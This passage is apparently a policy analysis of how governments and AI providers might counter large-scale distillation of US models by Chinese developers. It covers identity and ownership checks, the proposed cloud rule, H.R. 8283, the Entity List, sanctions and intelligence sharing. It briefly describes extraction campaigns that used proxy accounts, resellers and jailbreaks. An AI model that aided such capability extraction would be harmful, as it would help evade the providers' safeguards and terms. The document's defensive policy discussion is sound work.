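Banks have to check who their customers are so that criminals can't move money under false names. The same approach could make it harder to open thousands of accounts with an AI provider. A full check has five parts.

The provider first checks who the customer is. For a person, this usually means comparing a government identity document with a photograph. For a company, it means checking the legal name and registration number against official records and getting proof that the applicant may act for the company.

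The provider next identifies the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. A newly registered firm may have genuine papers yet belong to an AI laboratory that the provider has banned. US rules have long required banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account, a stricter threshold than Anthropic's ban uses.

The provider then checks who owns the card or bank account used for payment. Anthropic noticed that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods. Next, the provider compares the customer's registered address with where its requests come from, and asks for an explanation if a small company in one country sends all its requests from another.

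Finally, the provider keeps reviewing the account, because a customer that passed every check can later change hands or start sending tens of thousands of near-identical requests. Anthropic's tools for spotting coordination across accounts are part of this step.

OpenAI's checks cover part of this list. Under the rules it announced in April 2025, an identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI said it wanted to stop a small minority of developers from breaking its rules. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) suggested that the company might also want to prevent copying, after an investigation into a group linked to DeepSeek.

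The terms have since become stricter. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to a block. OpenAI may ask a business for its address, its tax or registration number, official documents and a description of how it plans to use the models. OpenAI may also check these against public records and screen the applicant for risk. The published list of requested information doesn't mention the business's owners, although the risk screening may cover them. Only certain products and models require verification, and an applicant who fails can keep using whatever was already available.

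Anthropic began asking some users of its consumer plans for government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The company had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

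AI companies decide for themselves how to check their customers, while banks are legally required to check theirs. The US government came closest to a similar requirement for computing in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing power, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). These companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). They would have to collect at least a name, an address, and the means and source of payment, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*. The National Law Review compared this to the records that banks keep. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign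 customers who trained large AI models that might be useful for cyber attacks.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, agreed with the goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Commerce had completed or withdrawn the rule. If it did complete the rule, companies would have a year to set up their checks, according to Mondaq. The proposal implements a 2021 executive order on cyber attacks and a 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The national emergency behind the 2021 order is still in force because the president extended it in March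 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

Even if completed, the rule would probably miss most distillation, because it covers customers who rent computers to run their own software, and a copier only needs to buy a model's answers. It would help where a copier reaches a model through an account with a cloud company. To cover other cases, Commerce would have to extend the know-your-customer duty to companies that sell access to models.

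In November 2026 Commerce issued a separate rule about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. Above a certain amount of computing power, whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm advises data centre operators to review how they check their customers. The rule doesn't regulate the sale of a model's answers, but it shows that the government already asks one part of the AI industry to trace ownership, and a similar duty for model providers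 would extend an existing idea.

### Resellers and bought conversations

Resellers are the main weakness of any check at sign-up, because a customer can pass on a model's answers without the provider knowing. The 2024 proposal was meant to address the equivalent problem in cloud computing by making foreign resellers check their own customers. That could work for legitimate services that offer many models in one place and want to keep their contracts. But the transfer stations that serve Chinese developers already break the providers' terms, so they are unlikely to report their customers honestly.

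A follower can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) suggests that direct distillation may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is harder to catch. The model's users may all have passed every check and asked ordinary questions, so the provider would find nothing unusual in its logs. These records are less useful than a planned dataset because the buyer can't choose the questions, and posted conversations did not make the Berkeley student models of 2023 more accurate. Records of long programming sessions are probably worth more, since they show a model using tools to complete real tasks.

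Imperfect checks can still help, because they make accounts more expensive to replace. If an account costs c to set up and handles m exchanges before the provider closes it, the copier pays an extra c/m per exchange. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges. If each had cost $100 to set up, an invented figure, the extra cost would have been about 9 cents per exchange, compared with 40 cents for a 10,000-token answer at the top list price. If the provider closed accounts after 100 exchanges, the extra cost would be $1, and the total would rise from 49 cents to $1.40. Identity checks raise c and quick detection lowers m, so they are much more effective together.

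### What the checks cost honest customers

Students, volunteer projects and two-person start-ups may lack the registration documents that a large company has and the staff to submit them, or may be based in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept. OpenAI lists expired documents, blurred images and technical faults among the common reasons for failed checks. It doesn't allow manual overrides, and it offers an appeal only in some cases. Anthropic also examines academic researchers and start-ups more closely because copiers have posed as them.

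Identity checks also create a privacy risk. Anthropic has an outside company, Persona, collect and store customers' documents and selfies, but sets the rules for how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* adds that Anthropic can consult the records when needed, for example in an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems, but it gathers them at a company that thieves would have good reason to attack, and customers can't change their faces after a theft as they would a password. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about such concentrations of identity data, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

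Providers could reduce these costs by asking for more proof of identity only as the risk rises. Someone who sends a few dozen requests a day to an older model could need only a payment card, while a customer who wants millions of tokens of reasoning from the newest model would have to prove who owns their company. Universities could vouch for their researchers, so providers would not need each person's passport. But large distillation campaigns also use small accounts with few checks, so providers would still have to look for coordination among those accounts.

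### When only one provider checks

Careful customer checks protect the answers of a provider's own model, but a follower may still be able to distill another provider's model, as Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests. A follower that switches loses only the difference between the model it wanted and the best one it can still use. If a rival provider releases an equally good model two months later and sells it with fewer checks, the stricter provider has delayed the follower by at most two months in the skills both models have. The checks hold the follower back more in any skill where the stricter provider's model is far ahead.

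The stricter provider also bears all of the cost, because it will lose some honest customers to competitors that don't ask for a passport. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. Anthropic wrote in February that no company could solve the problem alone, and called for a coordinated response from AI companies, cloud providers and governments.

By November 2026, the US government and American AI companies were both tightening restrictions on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Z.AI's reported delay of about a month is still the only public estimate of how much the protections against distillation have slowed a follower.

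Checks by every leading US provider could have a much larger effect than checks by one. A follower shut out of all the closed models could still download open-weight ones, because nobody checks who downloads them. But many of the best open-weight models come from the same Chinese developers that US agencies accuse of distillation, so those developers would have few models left to distill that were better than their own.

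## Sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence

An AI company can close the accounts of a rival that copies its model, but only a government can cut off the rival's supply of chips or freeze its money. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of distillation, threatened sanctions and tightened its rules on chips. As of early December, there was no public sign that the government had penalised any company for distillation itself.

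### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, he accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from US models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

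According to Just Security, the administration says in the memo that it will tell US AI companies what it learns about distillation campaigns, including who runs them and how. It also says it will help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memo gives agencies instructions but creates no new offence or penalty. It can hinder copiers only indirectly, by helping providers find and close accounts sooner. The main public result so far is the September warning in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA condemned "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" tactics (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Copiers can read public warnings too, so agencies would have to privately give companies the details most useful for catching copiers.

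Kratsios also warned the copiers that, as detection improves, companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. But a model that has already learned from Claude's answers keeps those skills when Anthropic closes the accounts, so his warning may apply only to future models.

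The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memo needs specific accountability measures and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai thinks the memo reflects American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open models.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

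Congress has a more detailed proposal, the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

The bill is aimed at "model extraction attacks". It defines these as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", where the querying does at least one of the following:

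- gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or regional bans
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train other models

Officials can infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and pattern, the use of coordinated accounts, or how closely their timing matches another model's development schedule.

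This definition avoids most of the weaknesses in existing law. A developer doesn't need a copyright or trade secret in its model's answers, because the bill also protects owners whose only rights are contractual. Copyright law, which can override state contract claims, would not override a federal statute of this kind.

The table shows what the bill would require as introduced. The bill calls resellers such as transfer stations "fraudulent account network providers" and exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the open internet.

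| Step | Deadline after enactment | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by the State Department and other agencies | 180 days | Foreign attackers and resellers |
| Report to Congress | 210 days, then yearly updates for three years | The same |
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | None stated | Those found to have conducted or directed an attack in the past year |
| Vote on adding companies to the Entity List | 210 days | Attackers and resellers active after the assessment, and their affiliates |
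| Blocking sanctions | Optional | Attackers and resellers found by the assessment or later reviews |

The assessment required by section 4 of the bill would also have to identify any foreign government agencies that helped, count the attempted attacks over two years, compare detection methods and estimate the economic damage. Just Security values the assessment because the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory's work, and it expects the assessment to answer that question. But the bill as introduced doesn't require that finding. Officials could meet every requirement by counting accounts and requests, without resolving the main dispute.

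The public list would leave out resellers unless they conducted or directed attacks themselves. It could also miss the campaigns that prompted the bill. If the bill had become law at the end of 2026, the assessment would have been due in late June 2027. The year before that date would not have included the Alibaba campaign, which Anthropic says ended on 5 June 2026.

The Entity List vote (section 5) is even narrower, covering only attacks that take place after the assessment is complete. If officials used all the time allowed, they would have just 30 days to observe any before the vote was due. A company that stopped before the assessment was complete would avoid the vote, whatever it had done earlier. That gives copiers a reason to stop, but it makes the bill milder than its supporters suggest. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses it, writes simply that the bill makes perpetrators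 eligible for the Entity List. The optional sanctions do cover past attacks.

### Private terms in a public law

Under the third test in the bill's definition, a company that opens an account in its real name, pays the full price and trains a rival model on the answers would commit an "attack" if the provider's terms forbade such training. Each provider could widen or narrow what counts as an attack by editing its terms. The government would then be helping to enforce a ban that a court might refuse to enforce under existing law.

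The definition also sets no minimum size. The White House memo is about "industrial-scale" campaigns, but the bill could cover a university group that trains a small model on 5,000 answers. Any foreign person who conducts an attack, not only a Chinese one, becomes an "entity of concern", so a French start-up could qualify, but an American one that did the same thing could not.

The bill's supporters can point out that officials would still have to vote before adding a company to the Entity List, and that the president could decline to impose sanctions. The bill also recognises training that follows a provider's terms as a legitimate research method. These are real safeguards, but they depend on officials using their discretion well. A start-up that technically meets the bill's definition of an attacker would find it hard to reassure investors, even if Washington would probably leave it alone.

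Punishing only industrial-scale fraud, as Fedasiuk proposes, would avoid most of these problems. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data, and that even a ban that worked would protect two or three leading American companies and harm every other developer. He also thinks the government already has the legal powers to punish fraud.

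Congress could bring H.R. 8283 into line with this principle by deleting the third test, limiting the first to technical and identity controls, and adding a minimum scale. These changes would barely weaken the bill in the cases that most worry US policymakers. Anthropic and OpenAI already bar Chinese laboratories, so a laboratory that wants to train on their models' answers normally has to deceive them or use a reseller that does. The narrower bill would not cover a company that distilled under its own name from a provider willing to serve it, but that provider would know who its customer was and could close the account.

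Neither version deals well with the buying and selling of other people's conversations with a model. The definition concerns how someone queries a model, and a laboratory that buys saved conversations from honest users may not have queried the model at all.

### Whether the bill reached the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so members try to attach their own proposals to it. In June, Huizenga proposed adding H.R. 8283 to the House version in the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment's text was largely the same as the bill's, but it put the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List, in charge of the assessment and the public list instead of the State Department.

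As of 8 December, there was no public sign that the final bill included the proposal. A senior House Republican released the text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that day. Huizenga had wanted a separate division for H.R. 8283, but none of the bill's nine divisions is named after it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three measures on chips. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long and could still contain parts of the proposal under another heading.

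Chip restrictions had more momentum. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The government still allows case-by-case sales of the older H200.

A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, develop guidance on distillation attacks. One of the sponsors argues that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance alone would do little to hinder a copier, and the largest providers probably know more about these attacks than the agency does. The guidance would be more useful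 to smaller providers and to the cloud companies that resell models, which have fewer people to study suspicious traffic.

If either proposal hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Entity List

The government can already put a copier on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a committee from several departments can add an organisation if it has reason to believe that the organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

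Commerce used this power in November 2026 against Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. The seven firms now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce didn't say in the rule that any diversion took place.

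ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Another, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Business Times. The government made the listings because of chips, but they may also hurt Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distillation.

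According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Z.AI's experience suggests that a listing doesn't stop a capable developer. Commerce put the company on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. In US government tests, its GLM-5.2 model, from June 2026, was still only about six months behind the leaders. Nobody knows how much sooner the model would have appeared without the listing. But a second listing for distillation would place almost no further burden on Z.AI, so the threat of one gives it no reason to stop distilling.

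For an unlisted company such as Moonshot, the main cost would be losing any chance to buy H200s and other US technology. A listing would not directly stop it from querying Claude, which it already has to do through other people's accounts. And a company will stop copying only if:

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty > value of copying

Suppose distillation is worth $100 million (an invented figure) to a follower. If the follower thinks it has a 5% chance of being listed, the listing would have to cost it more than $2 billion to deter it. The follower could reasonably assume the chance is low, because there has been no known listing for distillation in the more than nine months since Anthropic's first detailed accusations.

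The evidence for a listing is hard for outsiders to judge. Just Security notes that Entity List decisions often rest on classified records, which hold up well in court but don't convince the public. Officials have good reason to protect their sources, and a provider doesn't want to reveal how it detects copying. But the September advisory lists models that DeepSeek could not have used in the stated period, and more open evidence might have exposed this error sooner.

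H.R. 8283 would help somewhat by requiring an unclassified report, with classified material in an annex. But it would also bar officials from publishing a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. The companies with the best evidence, and the most to gain from a listing, would therefore decide how much of that evidence the public sees.

### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much harsher. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared a national emergency can freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on 21 July 2026 to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day, but as of early December no sanctions were known to have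 followed.

The Treasury may already have the authority to impose sanctions for distillation. A 2015 executive order on malicious cyber activity allows sanctions on people who use computers to take trade secrets or similar assets for commercial gain, and a later law covers significant trade secret theft. Officials would have to treat a model's capabilities as something like a trade secret to use either one, and no US court has yet done so in a distillation case. H.R. 8283 would remove that doubt by authorising sanctions for extracting a model's capabilities.

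The table compares the two penalties for a company such as Moonshot.

| Transaction | Company on the Entity List | Company under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| It buys US chips | Needs a licence, probably refused | Forbidden |
| A US bank handles its dollar payments | Generally allowed | Forbidden, and the bank must freeze its money |
| A US hosting company pays it to offer its model | Generally allowed | Forbidden |
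| A US company runs weights it has already downloaded | Allowed | Uncertain |
| A US provider unknowingly sells it answers through a reseller | Generally outside the rules | The provider could face a civil penalty |

Sanctions would hurt a company that wants foreign customers, investors or a stock market listing far more than one that sells only in China. Banks outside the United States often avoid sanctioned companies too, because they need access to dollars. Alibaba therefore has much more to lose than a small laboratory.

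Sanctions could also hurt American users of open-weight models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and sanctions would stop them from signing or paying for one. The effect on a company that downloaded the weights for free and built a product on them is less clear. IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to block the government's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open question.

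Just Security supports sanctions but accepts that these concerns are legitimate. It recommends periods for winding down existing business and general licences that would let harmless activity continue. A general licence to keep using published weights would protect American start-ups, but it would also preserve part of Moonshot's reach. Sanctions could not undo a release, so other Chinese developers could still train on K3's outputs or copy its design. Just Security concedes that this spread of capabilities is hard to curb by penalising individual companies.

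The burden on cloud companies is easier to predict. They would have to screen customers for links to every listed or sanctioned laboratory and its affiliates, and industry groups have already complained about this. Because providers could be penalized for serving a sanctioned company by mistake, they would have a stronger reason to adopt know-your-customer checks. They might also turn away honest foreign customers whose ownership is hard to trace.

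Just Security argues that optional sanctions work better than automatic ones because a president can threaten them, delay them or offer to drop them in return for better behaviour. This works only if the threat is credible, and the decision to hold off on DeepSeek shows that a president can also use this discretion to do nothing when relations with Beijing matter more. H.R. 8283 takes a middle course by making the assessment and public list compulsory but keeping the sanctions optional. Even if the president imposed no sanctions, a company's banks and customers would see its name on the list.

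### Export controls on weights

Export controls can also apply to the model itself. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. Open-weight models were exempt, and companies from close allies faced fewer restrictions. Officials would normally have refused licences for China.

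On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The wider rule also limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration said the rule would burden US companies and damage relations with the countries it restricted.

The rule would have done little about distillation in any case, because it did not cover a model's answers. It might have reduced the risk of theft by making it harder for a US company to place weights in a poorly protected foreign data centre, but a licence requirement does not stop someone from breaking into a server and stealing them.

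In June 2026 the government went further with one model, Claude Fable 5, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. The suspension prevented distillation through Anthropic but also cut off every paying customer. Export controls on access would be a practical way to fight distillation only if providers could quickly and reliably identify their users.

### Computing power abroad

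The most consequential measure of 2026 for Chinese developers is Commerce's rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which doesn't mention distillation. The rule has been in force since 19 November and rests on the same export control law as the Entity List. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), it tightens limits on chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and adds licence requirements for five other countries. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but Commerce may still revise it.

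A company distilling a rival's model needs chips to train its own model on the answers it buys, so the rule affects the expensive part of its work. The delays that insiders report or expect at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that losing overseas chips would slow Chinese developers far more than the safeguards against distillation have so far.

The rule doesn't discourage copying, though, because it treats a Chinese company that distils Claude the same as one that doesn't. It may make copying more attractive if it raises the price of computing. Suppose a follower would need $60 million of computing to reach some level of ability by itself, but only $20 million if it trained on a stronger model's answers. Distillation would save it $40 million, or $80 million if restrictions doubled the price of computing.

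FDD Action similarly calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls, and IAPS also wants a policy that deals with chips and distillation together. Such a policy could make access to computing depend on conduct, for example by refusing a company licences for overseas computing if officials find that it has run false accounts. Companies would then have a reason to stop. This would require better evidence than the government has published so far, and it could lead US officials to treat companies they distrust for other reasons more generously.

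The rule also burdens US allies and trading partners. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia planned to warn its data centres about the firms Commerce had just listed.

### Sharing what each provider sees

A copier banned by Anthropic can take the same payment cards and the same list of questions to OpenAI. If the two companies share what they find, OpenAI can recognise the copier sooner.

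Sharing intelligence could make detection much more likely. Suppose three providers each have a 40% chance of detecting a network of false accounts in a given month, and the network uses all three. If they share what they find and their chances are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so each provider's chance of learning about the network rises from 40% to about 78%. The copier then gets fewer answers from each account before it has to pay for a new one. The gain would be smaller if the network used different cards and addresses with each provider.

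Companies already share some intelligence about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that this sharing remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allows.

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. According to Just Security, sharing narrow security information, such as the signatures of fake accounts, would probably pass this test. But the outcome depends on the facts of each case, so cautious company lawyers slow down the sharing.

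The antitrust risk is greater if the companies go beyond exchanging information, such as the fact that 500 accounts use the same stolen card, and agree not to serve a particular company. Such an agreement looks like a boycott, especially when the excluded company is a competitor. The AI companies have an unusual conflict of interest because the customers they most want to exclude are the ones who might build a rival model.

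There is a precedent for removing much of the doubt. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly stated that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and other AI security risks. The Just Security article, written by someone who works at the institute, also calls for Congress to add a legal protection. H.R. 8283 would let companies report confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it doesn't cover sharing among companies.

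Any such protection should be narrow and should give wrongly accused customers a way to appeal. If each of the three providers wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, and each automatically bans any account another flags, an honest customer of all three is about three times as likely to be banned from each, and loses access to all three at once. Providers could reduce this risk by treating a competitor's report as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

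### What China can do in return

Chinese countermeasures may explain much of Washington's hesitation. On 22 June 2026, after the United States expanded a list of companies it links to China's military, China's Ministry of Commerce put ten American companies on its own export control list. Chinese exporters may no longer sell them "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. The order also forbids people in other countries to pass such goods made in China to the companies, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The ten companies, none of which develops frontier AI models, include the drone maker Teal Drones and two rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth.

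In September 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded more broadly this time, announcing sweeping controls on rare earth exports in October. The two governments suspended both measures for a year in November. H.R. 8283 would apply a similar ownership test to the affiliates of distillers.

Beijing has indicated that it would respond to action on AI as well. In July it denounced the proposed chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Martindale reported that in September it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

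The White House has to weigh these threats against its other business with China. It issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and President Xi, according to The Next Web. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when the two leaders met in September.

A sanction that delayed a Chinese model by a month would mainly benefit a few US AI companies, and Chinese retaliation might hurt manufacturers that depend on Chinese minerals. This favours narrow penalties for clear fraud, which Beijing would find harder to portray as an attack on Chinese technology in general. It also favours action against resellers, many of which are small businesses that matter less to the Chinese government than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Without the resellers, the laboratories would have to find another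 way to reach American models from China.
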